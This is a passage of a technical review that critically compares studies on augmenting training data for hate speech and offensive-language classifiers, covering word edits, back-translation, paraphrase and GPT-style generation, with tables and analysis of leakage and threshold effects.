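Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023), in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, compared a classifier's predictions on tweets before and after random edits. The predicted class changed in 23.5% of cases when 30% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and in 23.3% when 30% of the words were swapped. The changes went in both directions about equally often. These figures overstate how often the edits altered a tweet's meaning, since a classifier may change its prediction even when the meaning is intact.

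Some edits, however, clearly changed the meaning. "Man that is terrible" became "That man is terrible", and a synonym tool turned a promise of eternal love into an obscenity. In the same sentence, it replaced "me" with "pine tree state", a nickname for Maine, whose postal abbreviation is ME.

People who checked the edits found fewer errors. After applying a loose similarity filter to a cyberbullying dataset, Jahan and colleagues found wrong labels in 4% of texts with thesaurus synonyms and 6% of those with BERT's replacements. A strict filter, which kept only texts whose BERT representation closely matched the original, cut these rates to 0.1% and 0.5%. It also removed versions in which a tool based on word vectors had replaced "gay" with "jolly" or "festive". Such a filter makes the edits safer, but it also keeps the new texts close to the originals.

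Edited texts stay close to their originals, which limits what a classifier can learn from them. Small edits can teach it that a synonym, an extra word or a change of order rarely changes whether a text is toxic, and a thesaurus may supply a few words that the training set lacks. But adding nine edited copies of each of 700 hateful posts gives 7,000 texts that still express the original 700 ideas. If none of the 700 posts attacks disabled people or phrases hate as a question, the edited copies almost certainly won't either.

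### Early results on hate speech

In *Augment to Prevent*, Rizos, Hemker and Schuller (2019) tested augmentation on Davidson-2017 and two smaller Twitter datasets of racist, sexist and neutral posts. They used pre-BERT neural networks as classifiers and averaged every result over 20 trials. One method replaced words with others of the same part of speech that had similar word vectors. Another shifted and stretched each tweet within its padded input, without adding new words. The padding consists of zeros, which the software adds to short tweets because these networks need inputs of equal length.

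For one of the best networks on Davidson-2017, the results were:

| | Macro-F1 | Recall for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 68.8 | 21.1 |
| Word replacement | 69.1 | 23.0 |
| Shifted positions | 73.6 | 46.3 |
| Both | 74.1 | 49.6 |

Nearly all of the gain came from shifting positions. The new words added at most two or three points of recall, and replacing words using word vectors trained on the tweets lowered macro-F1 from 68.7 to 46.0. A third method, which generated tweets with a small neural network, also lowered macro-F1 slightly on this dataset.

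A change in class proportions is unlikely to explain the gain from shifting, because Rizos and colleagues balanced the classes in every pass through the data, with or without augmentation. But adding hateful examples made each pass longer, and the study had no control with plain copies to rule out an effect of the extra training. The gain probably doesn't carry over to BERT, which ignores padding. On the two smaller datasets, no method raised macro-F1 by more than 0.3 points. One of these datasets had only about 34 racist tweets, of which roughly eight would be in the test set, so an improvement would have been hard to detect there.

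Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, did include plain copies. They took Wikipedia comments labelled for threats and cut the training set to 25 threats and 7,955 other comments. Each of eight methods then expanded the 25 threats to 500, which lowered the ratio of other comments to threats from 318 to 16. The test set had 211 threats among almost 64,000 comments, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times.

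The methods ranged from editing words to generating new texts. One method replaced subwords, the fragments into which language models split words, with similar fragments. Another inserted a random harmless sentence into each copy of a threat. In the most ambitious method, the researchers briefly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the 25 threats and used it to write 19 new texts for each. They labelled all the new texts as threats without checking them.

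| Method | Logistic regression, macro-F1 | BERT, macro-F1 | BERT, precision | BERT, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copying | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EDA | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Thesaurus synonyms | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase dictionary | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Similar words | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Similar subwords | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
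| Added harmless sentence | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Mix of the last three | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

(The logistic regression in the table uses short strings of characters.)

With BERT, EDA did far worse than copying, and none of the word or subword replacement methods beat copying. The paraphrase dictionary matched it mainly because it changed so little of the text. When Juuti and colleagues varied the share of words that the thesaurus method replaced, BERT did best with the fewest replacements. The later comparison on eight abuse datasets is consistent with these results.

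Adding texts generated by GPT-2 led to the most detected threats of any single method, but also to many more false flags. Going by the average precision and recall, BERT trained on copies found about 76 of the 211 threats and flagged about 80 harmless comments. With GPT-2's texts, it found about 131 threats and flagged about 740 harmless comments, or 12 extra false flags for each extra threat. By the researchers' count of offensive words, GPT-2's texts widened the vocabulary much more than the word edits did. Some of these texts were probably not threats, which would help to explain the low precision.

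All these scores use a threshold of 0.5. No method improved the logistic regression's AUC, which was 0.973 without augmentation. The rise in macro-F1 from 0.53 to 0.70 therefore looks like the threshold effect that Assunção and colleagues describe.

Augmentation improved BERT's ranking of comments, raising its AUC from 0.816 to 0.898 with copies, 0.964 with GPT-2's texts and 0.977 with the mix. This is some of the better evidence that new text can do more than change the class share, at least with only 25 real examples. But adding harmless sentences raised the AUC to 0.956, nearly three-quarters of the way from copying to the mix, without any new threats. BERT may have gained more from learning to ignore the text around a threat than from seeing new kinds of threat. Juuti and colleagues don't give an AUC for EDA.

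When part of the experiment was repeated with 75 examples of hate against identity groups, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.75 with copying, 0.74 with harmless sentences, 0.68 with the mix, 0.65 with GPT-2 and 0.62 with subwords.

### Do stronger classifiers gain less?

Wei and Zou found that EDA raised average accuracy across five tasks by 3.0 points with 500 training texts, but by only 0.8 points with the full datasets. They predicted that pre-trained models such as BERT would gain little, which is plausible because a thesaurus adds less to BERT than to simpler models.

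Rastogi, Mofid and Hsiao (2020), in *Can We Achieve More with Less?*, found a pattern like this on Wikipedia comments, about 10% of which were toxic. They trained three classifiers on 5% of the available training data, with and without nine EDA versions of each comment:

| | F1 without EDA | F1 with EDA | F1 with all the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.7 | 73.6 | 80.1 |
| Support vector machine | 72.4 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
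| Bidirectional LSTM (a neural network) | 75.6 | 77.1 | 81.6 |

EDA's gain shrinks from 5.9 points for logistic regression to 2.1 for the support vector machine and 1.6 for the neural network, but the two better classifiers also had less room to improve. EDA closed about half of the gap to the full dataset for logistic regression and about a quarter for each of the other two.

Rastogi and colleagues augmented toxic and harmless comments alike, so the class share stayed the same. Even so, the gains may not have come from the new wording. In the software they used for logistic regression, ten near-copies of every comment weaken the penalty that keeps word weights small, and exact copies would do the same. The F1 and recall figures also imply that logistic regression's precision fell from about 95% to 89%, so part of its gain could have come from a lower threshold for flagging comments. The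 neural network's precision stayed at about 84%.

Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, extend the comparison to much larger models. They combined EDA-style edits with typing errors, restructured sentences and machine paraphrases, and used the results to balance the classes. Their datasets were a corpus of extremist tweets with much implicit hate, posts from Gab and Reddit, sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and a merger of all three. Macro-F1 before and after augmentation:

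| Classifier | Extremist tweets | Gab and Reddit | Stormfront | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (Delta TF-IDF) | 0.412 → 0.675 | 0.874 → 0.923 | 0.558 → 0.982 | 0.777 → 0.880 |
| DistilBERT | 0.444 → 0.525 | 0.900 → 0.907 | 0.772 → 0.752 | 0.836 → 0.796 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.487 → 0.454 | 0.903 → 0.864 | 0.802 → 0.800 | 0.857 → 0.846 |
| RoBERTa | 0.480 → 0.441 | 0.902 → 0.902 | 0.811 → 0.779 | 0.856 → 0.851 |
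| Gemma-7B | 0.490 → 0.540 | 0.842 → 0.837 | 0.733 → 0.712 | 0.804 → 0.794 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.483 → 0.527 | 0.912 → 0.908 | 0.815 → 0.753 | 0.863 → 0.856 |

The word-count model gained on every dataset, while the five pre-trained models lost in 15 of 20 comparisons, gained in four and tied in one. The word-count model's results, in the first row, are not credible, so this contrast is weaker support for Wei and Zou's prediction than it appears. After augmentation, the model's accuracy equals its macro-F1 to three decimals on every dataset. On Stormfront, where 11% of the sentences are hateful, an accuracy of 0.982 would correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.95. The match suggests that the researchers scored this model on balanced data that included augmented text. They also used cross-validation for it, so versions of the same sentence may have appeared in both the training and test portions.

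The other rows are more believable, though they come from a single random seed. In these rows, the benefit of augmentation does not decline steadily as models get stronger. On Stormfront, gpt-oss-20b had the highest score before augmentation and lost the most, but on the merged data it lost less than DistilBERT, a far smaller model. The gains of gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-7B on the extremist tweets may have little to do with new wording, because SMOTE with class weights raised their scores to 0.566 and 0.540, at least as high as augmentation did.

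Other experiments with pre-trained models had mixed results. In *LIDA*'s tests on two large sets of Wikipedia comments, EDA raised BERT's F1 from 75.6 to 79.2 on the first and from 76.8 to 77.5 on the second. On the first set, BERT gained more than two simpler networks did. But inserting only punctuation marks raised BERT's F1 to 82.1 and 78.0, so new words can hardly be the main reason for EDA's gains. The tests also had no control with unaltered copies of the comments.

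Leite and colleagues used self-training, in which one classifier labels new tweets and a second learns from the high-confidence labels. Across two datasets and five BERT-type models, adding synonym edits to those tweets lowered macro-F1 in six of the ten cases, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. No change exceeded 0.7 points. RoBERTa-large, the largest model, was among those that gained. The scores and standard deviations for word swaps are identical to those for synonyms in nine of the ten cases, which may be a reporting error.

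Pre-trained classifiers therefore seem to gain little from random word edits, but the evidence doesn't show that gains always shrink as models get stronger.

The edits' effect on false positives is also unclear. Rizos, Juuti, Rastogi, Leite, Nge and their colleagues did not test harmless posts that contain identity terms, and neither did *LIDA*. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) examines EDA's results by target group.

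Editing words may introduce new bias. Rastogi and colleagues noticed that their neural network trained with EDA associated the word "you" with toxicity, probably because insults often contain it. A classifier could make the same error with group names. Nge and colleagues protected hateful words and group names from editing, which helps preserve the label but also means that every new version of a hateful post repeats the name of the group it attacks.

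## Back-translation and paraphrase

Word edits leave most of a post unchanged, while back-translation and paraphrase change the wording, grammar and word order of whole sentences. The classifier therefore sees more varied ways of saying the same thing, but the rewording can also remove the slang and insults that often make a post hateful.

### From a post to its reworded versions

Back-translation has four steps:

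1. The developer picks a translation system and a pivot language, such as German.
2. The system translates a post into the pivot language and then back.
3. The developer discards versions that are identical to the original or too far from it.
4. The remaining versions get the label of the original and join the training set.

A pivot language close to the original tends to return almost the same sentence. A more distant one changes the sentence more, but may lack distinctions that matter. Nepali, for example, has several words for "you" that differ in politeness, while English has one. *NLPineers@ NLU of Devanagari Script Languages 2025* (Guragain, Poudel and colleagues, 2024) found that the respectful forms *tapai* and *hajur* often came back from English as the informal *timi*.

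The result also depends on decoding, the procedure that picks words from the probabilities the translation model gives them. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial sentences and returns the best one, which is usually fluent and predictable. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, which gives more variety and more mistakes. Top-p sampling is a compromise that, with p = 0.9, draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

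Developers get several versions of a post by sampling repeatedly or using several pivot languages. The system in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), which tries to tell hate speech from reclaimed language, back-translates the minority class through French, German, Russian and Persian. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), on the same task, also uses the term back-translation, but describes only translating each tweet into the task's two other languages with GPT-4o-mini, which triples the training set.

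The filter in step 3 often uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the lists of numbers with which a language model represents the two texts. Guragain and colleagues kept only versions with a similarity above 0.9. That sounds strict, but the model they used, XLM-RoBERTa, tends to give high similarities to almost any two sentences unless someone trains it further for this purpose. They don't report how many versions the filter rejected. A version that loses an insult is also still about the same topic, so it may pass.

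Paraphrase models don't use a pivot language. Some learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, while general-purpose language models follow an instruction to reword a text. The choices about decoding, number of versions and filtering are much the same as in back-translation.

### How a hateful post loses its hate

Take the invented post "lol these immigrants are clowns, send em all packing", with the label "hateful".

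| Possible new version | Does the label still fit? |
|---|---|
| Haha, these immigrants are clowns, send them all away | Yes, but the slang is gone |
| Haha, these immigrants are funny, send them all on their way | Doubtful |
| I find the current immigration situation hard to take seriously | No |

The first version is a valid example, though few people on social media write so neatly. The last would train a classifier to label polite talk about immigration as hateful.

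Back-translation can also make harmless posts insulting when they contain reclaimed words, which members of a group use for themselves although others use them as insults. If the pivot language can only translate "queer" as "odd", "so proud of my queer family" may come back as "so proud of my strange family". A developer who augments harmless posts too would then add an insult with the label "harmless".

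Ordinary back-translation seems to preserve most labels. Jahan and colleagues found that it changed 0.3% to 1.5% of labels across five datasets, two of them on cyberbullying and hate speech. Word replacement with BERT changed far more. Back-translation probably alters a text's style more often than its label. In one published example, "tonsss of hate groups" became "countless hate groups".

### Near-copies in the test set

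*Data Expansion Using Back Translation and Paraphrasing for Hate Speech Detection* (Beddiar, Jahan and Oussalah, 2021) reports some of the largest gains for these methods. It tests two older kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM, on five English datasets: posts from the question-and-answer sites AskFm and Formspring, offensive tweets from OLID, a small set of abusive tweets (Warner and Waseem), and Wikipedia comments.

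Back-translation doubled the size of each dataset. The paper lists Dutch as the pivot language among its contributions, but its methods section describes a system for English and German, so "Dutch" may be a slip for "Deutsch". For paraphrases, the researchers translated each text into French and then back with a mixture of experts, a model whose parts each produce a different translation. This made the datasets about ten times their original size. But the paraphrases had limited variety. Ten versions of one Christmas greeting differ by only a few words each, and several contain the garbled phrase "talk-you in 2009".

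The CNN's accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | No augmentation | Back-translation | Paraphrase | Both | Back-translation of hateful posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskFm | 93.7 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Formspring | 96.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 96.2 |
| OLID | 71.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 71.1 |
| Warner and Waseem | 90.0 | 92.3 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 90.8 |
| Wikipedia | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.5 |

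These scores are probably inflated, because the researchers seem to have split off the test set after augmentation. Their published algorithm rewords every text in the dataset, merges the new texts with the originals, and then prepares the training and validation sets. They also write that they split both the original and the expanded datasets into 70% for training and 30% for testing and validation. They don't describe any step that keeps a post and its reworded versions on the same side of the split.

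If each post has k reworded versions, and a random 30% of the expanded dataset is held out, some held-out texts will have other versions of the same post in the training set. The chance that a held-out text has none there is about 0.3^k. With one back-translation per post, that chance is 30%, so 70% of held-out texts have a near-copy in training. With nine paraphrases, it is 0.002%. The classifier can then score well by recognising reworded versions of its training posts, which won't help it with new posts.

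The OLID results fit this explanation. If the CNN's accuracy was still 71.6% on texts without a relative, it would need about 90% on the others to reach 84.7% overall, which is plausible for near-copies. With paraphrases, where almost every text has a relative, accuracy was 96%. The LSTM reached 100% on AskFm with paraphrases, but human labels for cyberbullying are too inconsistent for a perfect score to be believable. Some of the improvement may be real, but these numbers can't show how much.

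Leakage also undermines the comparison between augmenting every class and augmenting only the hateful one. Beddiar and colleagues conclude that augmenting every class works much better, with the largest difference on OLID. But if only the hateful tweets in OLID have a back-translation, about 33% of the held-out texts have a near-copy in training, compared with 70% when every class is augmented. The hateful share of the held-out texts would also rise from 31% to 47%, so the two accuracies would be measured on different mixes of posts. On four of the five datasets, augmenting only the hateful class gave lower accuracy than no augmentation, but the paper gives no recall figures for this comparison. The baseline is also inconsistent, since the unaugmented CNN's accuracy on OLID is 71.6% in this comparison but 78.1% elsewhere in the paper.

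The paper also reports an F1 of 98 on Formspring, against 56 for an earlier system. Most of that difference must come from how the researchers calculated F1. Their CNN had an F1 of 96.4 even without augmentation, while a CNN in the earlier work had an F1 of 48 at nearly the same accuracy.

### Hindi, Nepali, Indonesian and Malayalam

Augmentation is most attractive in languages with few labelled posts, but translation systems are often weaker for those languages. Guragain and colleagues used a dataset with 16,805 harmless and 2,214 hateful training texts in Hindi and Nepali. They back-translated hateful texts through English, applied the similarity filter, and duplicated all the hateful texts. They also added the development data to the training set. They report a final size of 13,695, which must refer to hateful texts only, since the original training set was already larger.

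Their final system came third of 31 for recall (77.6%) but only 17th for F1 (69.1%) on the organisers' separate test set. It combined three classifiers and flagged a text if any of them did, which raises recall but lowers precision however the classifiers were trained. The researchers report no run without augmentation, so it is unknown what back-translation contributed.

*Study of the Application of Text Augmentation with Paraphrasing* (Sari and Suadaa, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment in Indonesian, using 263 hateful and 1,307 other comments from a news site. In each of five rounds of cross-validation, Sari and Suadaa added synthetic texts only to the training data. They used Google Translate to back-translate comments through English, Chinese, Malay and Javanese, and generated paraphrases with three language models trained on 200,000 sentence pairs.

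Back-translation gave a lower F1 for the hateful class than any of the three paraphrase models, both with a support vector machine and with IndoBERT, an Indonesian version of BERT. The largest paraphrase model, mBART50, did best with the support vector machine. On clickbait headlines, which use formal language, back-translation did much better and beat all three paraphrase models when IndoBERT was the classifier. Sari and Suadaa attribute the difference to Google Translate's tendency to turn informal words into standard ones. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways too, and each test set had only about 26 hateful comments.

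An earlier Indonesian study, *Application of Text Augmentation to Handling Imbalanced Data Problem*, also found that non-standard words made the synthetic texts worse. In that study, back-translation raised F1 by up to 8% and synonym replacement by up to 5%. In both studies, adding more synthetic text did not always help, and Sari and Suadaa found that F1 tended to fall as the classes approached full balance.

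For Malayalam, Munawwar and Nandhini (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Data Augmentation with mBERT and MuRIL for Malayalam Offensive Language Detection*, report a rise in recall from 74% to 83%. They collected 30,231 YouTube comments, a quarter of them offensive, and compared several methods on two classifiers: MuRIL, which Google built for Indian languages, and mBERT, a multilingual BERT. Precision and recall for offensive comments, in per cent:

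| Augmentation | MuRIL, precision | MuRIL, recall | mBERT, precision | mBERT, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 74 | 75 | 80 |
| Back-translation | 85 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Paraphrase | 73 | 78 | 81 | 77 |
| Word and character edits | 86 | 79 | 78 | 82 |
| Gradient-guided edits | 83 | 83 | 77 | 80 |

The gradient-guided method edits only the words that it estimates contribute most to the classifier's score. To estimate each word's contribution, it starts from a neutral input, such as a blank text, and moves step by step towards the actual comment, measuring how strongly the score responds to each word. In an offensive comment, the words with the largest contributions are often the insults, so the method changes the words that the label is most likely to depend on.

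Its advantage appears only with MuRIL, which had the weaker baseline. With mBERT, the guided edits left recall at 80%, while back-translation and paraphrase each lowered it by three points.

Even the MuRIL gains are uncertain, because the runs seem to have used different test sets. The unaugmented classifier missed 263 offensive comments at a recall of 74%, which implies about 1,010 offensive comments in its test set. With back-translation, it missed 281 at 76%, which implies about 1,170. Munawwar and Nandhini don't describe how they split the data, so leakage is possible here too. Leakage could help explain why back-translation raised precision by 15 points, since adding examples of a rare class more often lowers it.

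### Rewriting by instruction-following models

Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, asked whether rewrites could replace the real posts entirely. Their main motive was privacy, since a search engine can often be used to trace a post in a dataset to its author. An annotator who searched for the original tweets found 60% to 62% of those still online, but found none by searching for the rewritten versions.

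One study used the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2 Chat on tweets labelled for offensiveness and posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. One set of instructions asked for a paraphrase, and another asked for a more informal version to counteract the model's tendency towards neutral language. In the paper's example, "This dude needs a tall glass of STFU" becomes a statement that he needs "a nice, big dose of 'shut the hell up'", which keeps the insult but spells out the abbreviation.

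Each kind of instruction produced at least nine rewrites per post. The researchers discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original in spelling. They also discarded rewrites that a classifier trained on the real posts labeled differently from the original. These label mismatches accounted for 95% to 98% of all rejections. The researchers then replaced each post with one of its remaining rewrites, chosen at random. They dropped posts with no remaining rewrites, which made up 14% to 33% of posts, depending on the dataset and instructions.

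Classifiers trained on these smaller synthetic datasets performed about as well on real posts from the same source as classifiers trained on the originals. With either kind of training data, macro-F1 was 0.78 for the tweets and 0.79 for the hate speech corpus. Results on other datasets were uneven. Training on rewritten hate speech posts raised the F1 for offensive tweets from 0.26 to 0.42 with paraphrases and 0.38 with informal rewrites. But training on rewritten tweets lowered macro-F1 on HateCheck from 0.52 to 0.51 and 0.47, respectively.

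A follow-up study, *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024), examined what the rewrites contained. Three models each paraphrased about 30,000 training posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus once. Two annotators then checked 1,000 rewrites from each model, half of them based on hateful posts.

Almost half of the rewrites no longer matched the original label, mostly because hateful posts had become harmless. One model turned a vulgar demand to stop queer feminist "bullshit" into a request to "kindly halt this conduct". Between 5% and 14% of the outputs, depending on the model, were refusals or descriptions of the post instead of rewrites. Without a filter, such texts can enter the training set labelled as hateful. Some harmless posts became hateful, including a sarcastic defence of "brown people" that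 one model turned into a sincere attack on them.

More than a third of the rewrites no longer mentioned the group named in the original. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell sharply, while mentions of religion and disability were less affected. Over half of the posts that mentioned several kinds of identity kept only one or none. Rewriting could therefore unbalance a dataset that a developer had balanced across target groups.

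The classifier filter rejected most rewrites of hateful posts. Before filtering, 26% of the rewrites were labelled "hateful", as in the real data. Afterwards, the share was 2% to 4%, which means that only about 5% to 12% of these rewrites passed. The annotators found hate in many more of them. A classifier trained on real posts probably misses hate in polite language, so such a filter removes mislabelled rewrites but also some of the new phrasing that augmentation should provide.

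This may also explain why the earlier experiment had fewer losses. If a hateful rewrite by Llama-2 has a 5% chance of passing, nine independent attempts give a 37% chance that at least one passes. Repeated attempts recover some hateful posts, but the rewrites that pass would still include a smaller share of hateful posts than the originals.

The effect on classifiers was surprising. The following scores are for RoBERTa-large with rewrites by Mixtral, the largest of the three models:

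| Training data | Same corpus, macro-F1 | Same corpus, hate-class F1 | Offensive tweets, macro-F1 | HateCheck, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.811 | 0.718 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Unfiltered rewrites | 0.754 | 0.670 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Filtered rewrites | 0.802 | 0.706 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| Real posts and unfiltered rewrites | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.619 |
| Real posts and filtered rewrites | 0.813 | 0.723 | 0.527 | 0.455 |

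The unfiltered rewrites, including those with wrong labels, gave by far the best results on the two unfamiliar datasets. Casula and colleagues suggest that more varied vocabulary makes the classifier less dependent on particular words. Another possible explanation is that the wrong labels make it flag more texts. If many mild texts are labelled "hateful", the classifier learns a broader definition of hate, which should help on tweets labelled for mere offensiveness. It should also help on HateCheck, where 69% of cases are hateful. Flagging every case there would yield a macro-F1 of 0.41, higher than the classifier trained on real posts achieved.

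The score of 0.665 is well above that, so the classifier learned to separate some hateful cases from harmless ones. But the study reports neither false positive rates nor results with tuned thresholds, so lowering the threshold of the classifier trained on real posts might have achieved part of the same gain.

Combining real posts with unfiltered rewrites is more promising, because performance on the original corpus did not decline. However, every classifier trained for three epochs, so those trained on the larger combined set also took almost twice as many training steps.

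The filtered rewrites alone included only about 700 hateful texts, 3% of the set, yet training on them gave a hate-class F1 of 0.706, almost as high as with 26% hateful posts. The few hateful rewrites that passed the filter were presumably the clearest examples of hate. Their quality seems to have mattered more here than their share of the set.

The words most typical of the hateful class also changed, from slurs and swear words in the real posts to words such as "woman", "homosexual" and "individuals" in Mixtral's rewrites. Training on such texts may therefore cause more false positives on posts that mention identity groups, but the study did not test this. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may soften posts more or less often.

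### Does rewording beat copying?

None of these experiments has a control group with plain copies of the hateful posts. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, do include one, though their task is to recognise emotions in Reddit comments. They augmented the five rarest of 27 emotions, from embarrassment (291 examples) to grief (75), and trained two classifiers, LaBSE and DistilBERT. The average F1 over these five emotions was:

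| Method | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Copying, five of each example | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| Back-translation with GPT-4 | 0.341 | 0.313 |
| Best GPT-3.5 paraphrases for LaBSE | 0.388 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases, one at a time | 0.313 | 0.307 |

Copying posts achieved 70% of the gain from DeepL's back-translations when the classifier was LaBSE and 62% when it was DistilBERT. The paraphrases that worked best with LaBSE did worse than copies when used with DistilBERT, and GPT-4's paraphrases did no better than copies with either classifier. New text written without a source post gave similar results to copying.

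DeepL's versions stayed closest to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87, and gave the most consistent gains. But similarity did not predict the results well. GPT-4-turbo's back-translations had a similarity of only 0.15, so many of them can hardly have been translations of the same comment. Yet using them gave F1 scores of 0.309 and 0.313, about the same as copying.

DeepL's versions outperformed copies by 0.05 with LaBSE and 0.08 with DistilBERT, but this may be partly due to quantity. Radliński and colleagues pooled translations through ten pivot languages, so each rare comment could have up to ten new versions, while the copying control stopped at five. Differences of this size could also be noise, because there were so few examples per emotion and no repeated runs were reported.

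*Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) compares back-translation through French with EDA and context-based word replacement. It tests them on film reviews split evenly between positive and negative, so the results don't show whether these methods improve detection of a rare class.

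## Generating new examples with language models

Word edits, back-translation and paraphrase rework one real post at a time, so the new versions add little that the originals don't already express. A language model can also write posts that aren't based on any single original. If none of the real posts phrases hate as a question, the model may still write some that do, because it was trained on far more text than the developer has labelled. When asked for hateful posts, it may also write ones that aren't hateful, or refuse to write any.

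### The standard pipeline

Most studies use some version of the method in *Not Enough Data?* (2019), which has four steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier on the gold data.
2. The developer adapts a language model to the same gold data, either by fine-tuning it on posts from each class or by putting a few labelled posts in the prompt.
3. The language model writes many texts for a given class, usually far more than the developer needs.
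4. The classifier from step 1 scores these texts. The developer keeps those that it assigns to the intended class, adds them to the gold data, and trains a new classifier on everything.

The original method ranks the texts by the classifier's confidence and keeps the top ones in each class, while Casula and Tonelli keep every text whose intended label matches the classifier's. Some check is necessary, because when Juuti and colleagues did without one, GPT-2's texts led BERT to flag many more harmless comments.

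### What the filter throws away

The filter has learned only from the gold data, so it is least reliable on the kinds of text that the gold data lack. Suppose a generator has written three texts for the hateful class, and the filter keeps anything that scores at least 0.7 (the texts and scores are invented):

| Generated text | Score | Kept? | Really hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are thieves, kick them all out | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
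| Funny how the till is always short when an immigrant is on shift | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner again | 0.75 | Yes | No |

The classifier gains little from the first text, because it already recognises such posts. It would learn most from the second, which the filter drops. The third passes the filter because the classifier treats "Muslim" as a sign of hate, and retraining on it would strengthen that error. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) notes more generally that this kind of filter greatly reduces variety and that a classifier can't improve much from texts it already recognises.

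The odds rule from earlier gives an extreme version of this argument. Synthetic hateful texts raise the odds only for the kinds of text they include, and the filter rejected everything that scored below 0.7. The odds therefore rise only for texts that a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged anyway, so an ideal classifier would make the same decisions as before.

Real classifiers can still gain something from filtered text, because they apply what they learn from one text to others. "Immigrants are thieves and grifters, kick them all out" would pass the filter because of its familiar words, and it could teach the classifier the word "grifters". Filtered text can add vocabulary for familiar kinds of hate, but it is much less likely to introduce a new kind.

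A lower cut-off lets in more unfamiliar hate, but also more wrong labels. The survey describes other filters, developed for generated questions and answers. One drops a text if including it raises the loss on validation data, which helps with unfamiliar hate only if the validation posts contain some. Another gives priority to texts that add many new words. The same work also trains on the synthetic texts first and then on the real ones, so that the real ones can correct some errors.

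### An early success with GPT-2

Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, used the pipeline on a large scale. For each of five hate speech datasets, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on hateful posts and another on harmless ones. The models generated short texts without prompts. A BERT classifier trained on the same gold data then discarded about two-thirds of the supposedly hateful texts, with a cut-off of 0.7. Wullach and colleagues added equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts to the training data, up to 240,000 in total.

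The following hate-class scores are for BERT with 80,000 added texts:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta-2018 | 73.0 → 84.9 | 65.0 → 67.8 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Stormfront | 60.9 → 71.9 | 56.2 → 60.2 | 58.5 → 65.5 |
| Davidson-2017 | 98.1 → 87.5 | 70.6 → 86.8 | 82.1 → 87.1 |
| SemEval | 69.6 → 68.5 | 53.5 → 85.1 | 60.5 → 75.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 94.4 → 97.9 | 94.4 → 96.9 | 94.4 → 97.4 |

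The scores are high partly because the researchers kept only posts labeled hate or non-hate. In Davidson-2017, this left about 6,000 of nearly 25,000 tweets and removed the hardest distinction, between hateful and merely offensive posts.

Adding 240,000 generated texts raised average F1 across three classifiers by a relative 3% to 13%, mostly through higher recall. The gains are too large to be noise, since repeated runs differed by only about 0.7 points. A change in class share can't explain all of them either. The Founta-2018 test set has roughly 1,170 hateful posts and 9,430 harmless ones. Based on its precision and recall, BERT found about 758 of the hateful posts and flagged 280 harmless ones before augmentation. Afterwards, it found about 791 and flagged 141. Moving the threshold can't both increase the number of hateful posts found and reduce the number of harmless posts flagged, so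 BERT must have ranked the posts better.

But the experiment had no control trained on copies of the original posts, so the better ranking may not come from the new wording. On Stormfront, 240,000 extra texts make the training set about 32 times larger, so the classifier takes about 32 times as many steps if the number of epochs stays the same. Some baselines also look undertrained. RoBERTa, usually the stronger model, had an F1 of only 55.0 on Founta-2018 before augmentation, and most of the differences between the three classifiers disappeared afterwards.

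Wullach and colleagues also compared generated texts with real posts from the other four datasets. As few as 10,000 generated texts raised average F1 more than roughly 80,000 real posts did (8.1% against 7.0% for BERT). This suggests that developers shouldn't expect much from adding someone else's dataset. It doesn't show that GPT-2 writes better examples than people do, because the real posts were mostly harmless and were labeled under different definitions of hate.

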